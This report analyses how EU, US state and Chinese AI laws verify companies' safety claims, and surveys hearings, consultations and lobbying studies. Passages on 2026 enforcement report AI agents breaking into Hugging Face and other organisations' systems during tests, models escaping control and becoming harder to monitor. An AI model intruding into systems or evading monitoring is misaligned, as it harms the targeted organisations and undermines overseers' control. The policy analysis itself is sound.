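5. If the company broke the law, the Commission can require it to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under Article 93. It can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of step 4. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the company's employees have. An official with that access could test Astra without its safeguards, whether or not OpenAI agreed. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests officials run.

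The regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether an expert tester shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the tester has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators because they work for developers.

A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. In urgent cases, the Commission can act sooner and use interim measures to keep a model off the market, based on an initial finding that the company broke the Act. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed based on incorrect information.

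Step 1 is probably the weak point, because someone has to suspect that a result is wrong, and a plausible number in a long report may not attract attention. Whether anyone notices depends partly on staffing. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *Fortune* later reported plans to add 38 people. An open letter from The Future Society and two other civil society groups, whose signatories include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter proposed that the EU build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests.

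### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission asked these companies, which had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office, about transparency and copyright. It sent separate letters about safety, security and external testing to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom it did not name.

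By October attention had moved to that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not independently verified it. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and how well developers can monitor them, according to the European Commission.

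The first answers did not satisfy the Commission either, and on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. OpenAI had itself disclosed such a problem in Astra, so its voluntary admission may have helped the Commission decide what to ask.

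Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. Fines for misleading answers do little to solve that problem, because a company can answer honestly and still omit an incident it has not noticed.

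In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any such case will depend partly on Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, since it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Still, the exemption is explicit, and a court might well side with the companies, at least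 for models they had not yet released. If so, the Act would be weakest before release, when outsiders know least about a model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any.

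The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may therefore not qualify, unless it deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

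SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

In the hypothetical hacking case, a California official could start from the published risk summary but would have no power under SB 53 to run the model. An employee might come forward, since the law protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic dangers, or an outside researcher might get a result that contradicts the company's. The attorney general could then investigate and seek the internal test records, including anything the company had blacked out of its public documents, since it must keep that material for five years. To win, the state would have to show that the statement was misleading and that the good-faith exemption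 did not apply. That would be hard to show if the dispute were over which of two tests was better.

Bommasani and colleagues had recommended whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and SB 53 includes both. They had also recommended legal protection for outside evaluators and ways to verify companies' claims independently, but SB 53 does much less in these areas.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline and the dedicated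 office should make it easier to spot discrepancies between a company's reports and other evidence. But the office will still start with the company's account, and it has no routine duty to test models.

Both laws may be temporary. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

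### China's filing rules

In practice, China requires approval before many AI services reach the public. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Article 19 requires them to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give technical help.

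The company, or an outside firm it hires, does the first assessment, but official guidance specifies the tests in much more detail than the American laws do. The technical document TC260-003 of 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers had to find at least 90% of the answers acceptable in a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

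Officials then do some testing of their own. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that local branches of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were asking companies' models batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, and reviewing their training data. A company that lied about how its chatbot discusses the country's leaders would therefore run a serious risk of being caught before launch, and the regulator could keep the service offline.

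China checks more for itself than California does, but largely for a different kind of danger. Its 2024 guidance dealt mainly with what a model writes, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations. A model can give acceptable answers on all of these and still be very good at breaking into computers, so China's checks might miss that skill.

| Law | Who makes the assessment | Who can check it, and with what access | What follows if it is false or the result is bad |
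|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider | National authorities, with documents and the power to evaluate | Corrections; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider; under the Code also external evaluators, with two exceptions | The AI Office and its experts, with access up to source code and weights | Restriction or recall; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
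| California, SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general, with records but no special power to test; readers of published reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | A state office, with the developer's reports; the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, Interim Measures | The provider or a firm it hires | The internet regulator, with its own questions and inspections | No launch, suspension, or penalties under other laws |

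### Whether the laws add anything to the promises

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argues that the American laws and the EU's Code gave voluntary frameworks legal weight but left their substance and verification to the companies. The history of SB 53 supports her point about substance. The law turned the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a duty for large developers, but it set no maximum level of risk.

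Gallagher's best evidence is what Anthropic did just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law. Gallagher says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. That commitment was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it did not affect the compliance framework. Requiring companies to keep their written commitments gives them a reason to write weaker ones.

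Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a critic of prescriptive rules, thinks SB 53's lack of detail may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. As with the White House accord, this speed of change is a reason not to prescribe tests, but it does not explain why SB 53 requires no outside check of the results.

Defenders of disclosure laws also reply that these laws make lying punishable. Previously, a false claim in a voluntary safety report was a matter for general laws on fraud and consumer protection, if it was illegal at all. Now the developer in the hypothetical case would be breaking a specific duty, and its lawyers would have good reason to ask about the missing test before publication.

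The size of the penalty affects how seriously companies assess themselves. Gallagher contrasts SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion. She also cites yearly revenue of nearly $20 billion for Anthropic. The EU Act's limit of 3% would allow a penalty of nearly $600 million on that revenue.

But a rule against false statements does not stop a developer from choosing an easy test, passing it and truthfully reporting the result. To catch that, an official needs to run a harder test on the same model. The EU Act gives the Commission the power to request a model's source code and weights, which no company had promised Brussels in a voluntary framework. The Commission had not publicly reported using that power by December 2026.

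## Who speaks at hearings and in written consultations

Officials hear from AI companies long before a law requires anyone to report anything. Legislators hold hearings, and agencies ask for written comments on rules they are considering. Most of what companies say in these hearings and comments is public, so researchers can count who spoke, check what evidence they presented, and compare it with what officials later said and wrote.

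### Witnesses in Congress

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts the witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell to 15%.

The witness totals are for single years, but the percentages are for whole Congresses, which last two years. The 13% is for the 115th Congress, of 2017 and 2018, so applying it to the 5 witnesses from a single year wrongly gives less than one person. The smallest number of witnesses that fits all four of that Congress's percentages is 23, of whom 3 would have come from industry.

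| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

"Nearly tripled" sounds more precise than it is, because if industry started with 3 witnesses, one more or one fewer would have changed its share by about four percentage points. The 2025 percentages fit 38 witnesses from industry, 15 from academia, 10 from government and 39 others. On those numbers, academics' share fell even though their number did not, because Congress heard from far more people. The "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, was slightly larger than industry in 2025, although Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group.

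Industry's share had doubled by 2021–22, before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject for hearings. It then stayed flat while the number of witnesses rose sharply, and increased again in 2025. Stanford HAI suggests that companies now build most frontier models and pay for most of the infrastructure, which makes them more useful as technical sources and more active in shaping policy. Committees also choose their witnesses, so the figures partly reflect whom legislators wanted to hear.

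The published categories do not separate frontier developers from other companies. The House heard 36 witnesses on finance and economic policy, but an executive at a bank that uses AI has different interests from one at a company that trains it. A smaller set of hearings shows more clearly who the industry witnesses were and what senators thought of them.

### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 15 hours of testimony covered subjects from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach recorded each witness's affiliation, then sorted passages of one to six lines into themes to find ideas about AI that participants shared.

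The paper gives two different counts of the participants. Its description of the method says that 21 people testified, but a later passage says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. The appendix lists 21 people:

- Eight have "tech industry" as their only label. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of Nvidia.
- Three more have it together with a label for academia or ethics research, which makes 11 with a current industry label.
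- Two others used to work in the industry.

Industry's share is 38% on the narrow count and 52% on the wider one. Neither figure supports Leach's description of the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry. The wider count also includes Gary Marcus, who is unlikely to represent companies' views. More strikingly, none of the 21 participants is labelled as currently from civil society, though one is labelled as formerly from it.

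The study identified three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared. One was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI was building tools that might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do these things. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat.

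Leach offers a similar but weaker example from Senator Dick Durbin, who spoke of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do. Large promises also came from outside the companies. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, valued artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, at $14 quadrillion or more if anyone built it.

Another shared idea was that nobody can stop AI. Dally told senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some experts had called for one. He said this while chairing a hearing where two of the three witnesses, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed the best-known letter asking for a pause.

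Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism", the view that American companies build technology that carries American values and that America should regulate it in a market-friendly way. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven approach. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". Under such rules, officials would have little reason to test a frontier model before anyone used it.

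The order of the quotations doesn't always support Leach's account, in which industry put these ideas forward and senators took them up. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before Gupta testified at the fifth. Senators could have picked up these ideas from companies in private, from the press or from older debates about the internet. The paper quotes representative examples and does not report how often each idea came up, so it shows that both groups expressed these ideas but not where the ideas began.

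The example of Altman's caveat is still useful because both statements are on the record and their order is clear. A government can receive a properly qualified statement from a company and then drop the qualification itself, which no rule against misleading officials would prevent.

Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but much of this testimony was prediction, and nobody can show that a forecast about curing cancer is false on the day an executive makes it. Checking is also limited because senators can question an executive, and a critic such as Marcus can contradict him as a fellow witness, but neither gets to see the test records of the company's models.

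### The evidence in written comments

Written consultations leave more room for evidence than hearings. When a US federal agency plans a rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and has to consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also issue "requests for information" earlier in the process. Wagner based her theory of information capture on a study of this kind of rulemaking.

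Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and found 40 consultations by 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These consultations drew 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped submissions shorter than two pages, copies from letter-writing campaigns, and files merely attached to a comment, which left 2,664.

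The researchers then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against a set of comments they had marked up by hand. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct, and the models found 81% to 90% of the citations marked by hand. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites, and the commenters into six groups. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments.

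Longer comments cite more, so the statistical model adjusted for length, as well as for differences between consultations and for organisations that commented more than once. A business comment of average length had about 4 citations. At the same length, a university comment had 2.40 times as many and a civil society comment 2.32 times as many, both between 9 and 10. Individuals cited the least, at 0.62 times the business rate. Doubling a comment's length was associated with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a university typically cited as much as a business that had written twice as many words.

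The table compares the organisations. Its last two columns cover only research articles.

| Type of commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of equal length | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own | Share of that own research that was preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 15.6% (117 of 748) | 64.1% (75 of 117) |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.6% (7 of 443) | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
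| Government body | 2.15 | 15.6% (27 of 173) | 18.5% (5 of 27) |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 13.7% (179 of 1,302) | 48.6% (87 of 179) |
| University | 2.40 | 40.3% (462 of 1,146) | 38.5% (178 of 462) |

Commenters also cited different kinds of sources. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and a typical business comment cited 83% fewer research articles than websites. Universities cited research at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited only slightly more research than businesses, but 3.33 times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally about their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, anyone judging industry's contribution should read both sets of comments together.

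A preprint is a paper put online before other researchers have reviewed it for a journal or conference. Preprints made up 41.9% of all the research citations, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they used them. Citing preprints is normal in a field where a paper can be out of date by the time a journal prints it. But when commenters cited their own research, businesses used preprints more often (75 of 117 citations) than universities did (178 of 462). In those cases, an agency was reading a company's own research before any outside reviewer had approved it, which is close to self-assessment. Still, 75 citations is a small number across hundreds of business comments, and the researchers present the result only as a lead for further study.

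### Why the researchers doubt that comments alone produce capture

Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited fewer research articles in their comments than universities, civil society groups or government bodies did. About half of business comments cited the company's own work at least once, counting sources of every kind, a share not reliably different from that of the other groups. These findings are evidence against the idea that companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material, since their comments should then have contained more technical sources than other people's, and more of their own work.

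Self-citation depended much more on the particular organisation. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. In the discussion, Tran and colleagues write that businesses cite their own research most often, but their figures show that universities do so far more. They conclude that any danger of information capture through comments comes from a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole.

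This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with footnotes, but weaker evidence against Wagner's theory. She was concerned about the volume of material, whereas the main comparison holds the length of comments constant. The study also left out attached reports and papers, which can take officials longer to read than the comment itself.

A citation is only one kind of information. A developer describing how its own model behaves may have nothing to cite, because nobody else has studied the model. Tran and colleagues recognise that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own authority. If an agency cannot test the model, an uncited statement from its developer may be both the most important statement in the consultation and the hardest to check.

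The measure of self-citation probably misses some company material. It depends on records of who wrote each source, which Tran and colleagues note are more complete for research articles than for websites. AI companies publish many of their safety claims, including system cards, on their own websites, so a business comment that relied on these pages could appear to contain less self-citation than it did.

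The researchers describe businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options in front of officials. The second label is generous, because the study did not examine what argument each citation supported, and a campaign group can cite thirty papers that all support the same conclusion. The criticism of businesses is easier to accept, because companies often call for "evidence-based policymaking" but supplied comparatively little published evidence when agencies asked for it.

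### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

The two-page minimum in that study excluded 10,452 comments, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. This made sense for a study of citations, but it left out most of the members of the public who had commented. The consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives a better idea of what those people wanted to say.

The White House asked for comments in February 2025, and two months later the government published 10,068 of them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the responses, then read 45 of them closely. They counted 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They set aside another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. (Carvão is a former IBM executive who now invests in and advises technology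 companies.)

On these figures, civil society sent 97% of the usable comments, but the category is so broad that the number means little. It includes private individuals, universities, campaign groups, trade associations and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The US Chamber of Commerce is in the same category as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation.

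What the companies asked for is more informative than how many of them wrote. Several of their requests were about who should judge whether AI is safe:

- Anthropic wanted the government to build up its own ability to test models and to keep the AI Safety Institute, the body since renamed CAISI. It said developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them.
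- IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory audits by outsiders.
- Google supported publishing model cards and technical reports, provided that companies did not have to reveal trade secrets.
- OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to a patchwork of state laws, and OpenAI and Google asked for federal rules to override them.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable bias audits. Carvão and colleagues found that industry generally favoured light regulation but was not unanimous, and that Anthropic was unusual in pressing for safety measures. The 463 civil society comments to which the software could assign only one worldview were mostly hostile to the way AI was developing. Many called training on copyrighted work theft, and some called for development to stop.

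The administration published its plan in July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan with the comments using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effect on people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns, such as security and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

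The government had announced its aims before anyone commented, so the plan's resemblance to the companies' letters does not show that the companies influenced it. NITRD, the federal computing research programme whose website hosts the responses, states that the plan was meant to sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. These aims came from an executive order of January 2025. An administration that sincerely held them would have written a similar plan even if it had read none of the letters. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, someone alleging capture would have to show that industry caused the policy.

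An overlap in topics can also hide disagreement between companies. Anthropic and Meta both wrote about national security, but Anthropic wanted strict export controls and Meta opposed such controls on openly released models. A plan that discusses security at length could please only one of them.

Who responds to a consultation depends heavily on how the government runs it. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, attributes differences in who responded partly to outreach and consultation design. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 23.7% and nonprofits 14.3%. The mix was more even for California's frontier AI report, for which Bommasani and colleagues sought comments from experts. They received over 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each contributing at least a quarter. That balance may reflect whom they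 reached more than who was interested.

### Codes and standards in Europe

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of its detail to documents that other bodies write, so outsiders can do more than comment. Companies and civil society both contributed to one of these documents, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The month the code came out, 38 organisations from the creative industries complained that the EU was implementing the Act in a way that favoured model developers, according to Stanford HAI. These organisations have a commercial interest of their own, since they want payment for the work that developers use in training.

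Technical standards matter more for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. If a company follows the official European standards, its system is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. In 2021, two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to work on AI standards. Its members help write the standards that companies will later use to assess their own systems.

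*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that EU law requires standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" participation by small businesses, consumer groups and others. Critics doubt that this is enough. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) argues that industry has significant influence in standards organisations, while civil society groups often go unheard, partly because many have no representation at EU level. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that the vast majority of stakeholders in European work on AI standards represent the AI industry and have technical backgrounds. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) repeats an older warning that the results of standardisation may favour large companies over citizens and small firms. It adds that standards bodies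 fund themselves by charging for access to their documents, which is a bigger obstacle for charities than for large companies.

Engineers from AI companies belong on standards committees. They know which properties of a system can be measured, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. But some of the questions are political. If hiring software makes more mistakes about one group of applicants than another, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and knowing how the software works does not settle that. When most of the people deciding come from companies, the companies influence the rules as well as the information governments receive.

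### What counting voices leaves out

Research on American rulemaking is mixed on whether public comments affect the outcome. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that business comments had unusual influence. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

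Agencies may cite a comment without changing the rule in response. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to protect the rule in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company could therefore overstate the company's influence.

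Counts can also miss a company's influence, because it may persuade an official in a private meeting or through paid lobbyists without testifying or sending a comment. British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but an entry usually gives only the organisation's name and a few words about the purpose. The lists can show that a minister met an AI company and how often, but not what the company claimed about its models or whether the minister believed it.

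## Studies of regulatory capture and lobbying

Much of what AI companies tell officials in private leaves no public record, so researchers have studied it by interviewing people who work close to policymaking and reviewing press reports. They have found many companies trying to influence AI policy, but it is much harder to show that the companies captured it.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss require evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended and caused the move before they call something capture. They compare the usual evidence to neighbours hearing a father and son argue a few days before someone killed the father. The argument would give the police reason to question the son, but it would not be enough on its own to convict him.

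Studies of regulatory capture are usually weakest at showing that industry influence caused a decision. According to Carpenter and Moss's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions match what the regulated industry wanted, but few have ruled out other explanations, such as the public wanting the same thing. To rule that out for an AI law, a researcher would need something like its successive drafts, the companies' letters, and evidence of what officials had planned before the letters arrived.

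Few people are well placed to collect that evidence. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter liked a US senator's proposal to give the job to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, because they have the power to investigate. But he worried that they were already too busy. He also worried that universities might not be independent enough, because they take money from companies and governments.

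### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed participants a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table made the answers easy to compare, but may have prompted participants to name things they would not have thought of themselves.

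The four most common answers were:

- **Agenda-setting (15 interviews)** is influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Companies told policymakers that regulation would cost America an AI race with China. They also published rules of their own, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and some interviewees worried that these would become the starting point for the law.
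- **Advocacy (13)** includes private meetings, dinners and briefings. One interviewee said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because a refusal looks like a snub.
- **Academic capture (10)** is influence over the researchers whom officials consult. Companies fund university labs and supply computing power. At a conference on the ethics of AI, one interviewee asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.
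- **Information management (9)** means withholding some facts and promoting others. An interviewee pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another said that companies pick out examples of responsible use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary.

Companies that rely on information management don't need to overwhelm policymakers with documents. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the problem that worried Wagner, which fits the finding that business comments cite relatively few sources. A former congressional staffer described a subtler problem, which is that companies like to argue about technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows them better and can always produce more.

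These interviews are good evidence that companies were trying to influence policy. They are weaker evidence about the public interest, because interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The study did not trace any American policy back to a company's efforts, and most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. In early 2024, no American rules for such models were being enforced, so there was little regulation to capture. Interviewees mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or no rules at all.

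### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) want policymakers to treat regulatory capture as an emergency. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they list 27 "mechanisms of capture", ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerated claims about technology. They found 249 cases in 100 news articles.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coverage of four events, namely the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In fact only 75 were chosen that way, all of them from Reuters. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing articles about regulation and capture. The two sets gave very different results:

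| | Researchers' forum | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Cases of capture patterns | 79 | 170 |
| Cases per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention moves between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture pattern | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying appeared in ten of the forum articles but only two of the Reuters ones. The Reuters set is the fairer sample, though it still leans towards conflict. The researchers started with more than 24,000 search results, kept headlines containing words such as "antitrust", "regulat", "Musk" or "Meta", and chose relevant articles by hand. News reports also leave out any lobbying that no journalist heard about, so the true amount could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

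Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44, and none of the same patterns for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any case on which they could not agree. In one article, the French developer Mistral had formed a partnership with a German defence company, reportedly to get closer to the German government. One coder labelled this economic coercion of a government and the other did not, so they removed the label from that article and decided to use it only for explicit threats. Such discussions catch mistakes, but the coders agreed so little at first that another pair might have reached quite a different total.

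The more serious problem is that several of the patterns, such as breaking copyright or privacy law, are not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that breaks these laws may deserve punishment, but it has not changed the law or persuaded a regulator to treat it leniently. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The figure of 249 is best read as the number of times coders recognised a possible tactic in the press.

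The study is more useful as a record of arguments against regulation, which appeared in nearly half of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15), while 12 articles appealed to competitiveness. In eight of those 12, the coders also found a government repeating the industry's position. As with the Senate hearings, this shows that officials and companies shared an argument, but not which of them had it first.

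### Safety as an argument against oversight

Companies can also use their own safety work to argue against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on a 2003 paper about file-sharing software by the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu distinguished avoiding a law, for instance by designing a product so that the law is hard to apply, from changing it, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use protective technologies for both.

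Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, citing safety, security and privacy. The design protects users, but it also prevents Meta from reading their messages, which spares the company the expense and embarrassment of deciding what to do when a government demands them.

Another example is Google's response to a consultation on the EU's AI Act. Google wanted developers to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit who can see personal data. It added that this would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets or to give authorities direct access to the data. Privacy is a good reason to restrict access, but if regulators accept it without looking for a secure way to inspect the data, they have to take the company's word for what the data contains.

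When AI companies try to influence future laws, they often point out that the science of testing AI is young. In Anthropic's 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Dario Amodei gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI suggested that the US government focus on improving the tests. Yew and Judge think such arguments steer regulators towards voluntary standards, with the companies as the technical authorities.

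Amodei had a point, since a law that prescribes a bad test may be worse than one that prescribes none. But tests too immature for a legislature to rely on are also a poor basis for a company's assurance that its model is safe. Yew and Judge accept that protective technologies may work as advertised, but show that they can also serve a company's interest in lighter regulation. Their finding is relevant to motive but doesn't establish that any law changed as a result.

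### Lobbying, elections and changes of job

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. But industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI was 27% in 2023–24, so the debate looks much more balanced from hearings alone. In Brussels, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. "Industry" in these counts includes more than frontier developers, and none of the counts measures how often the lobbyists succeeded.

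The prospect of political spending can affect politicians before anyone spends the money. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

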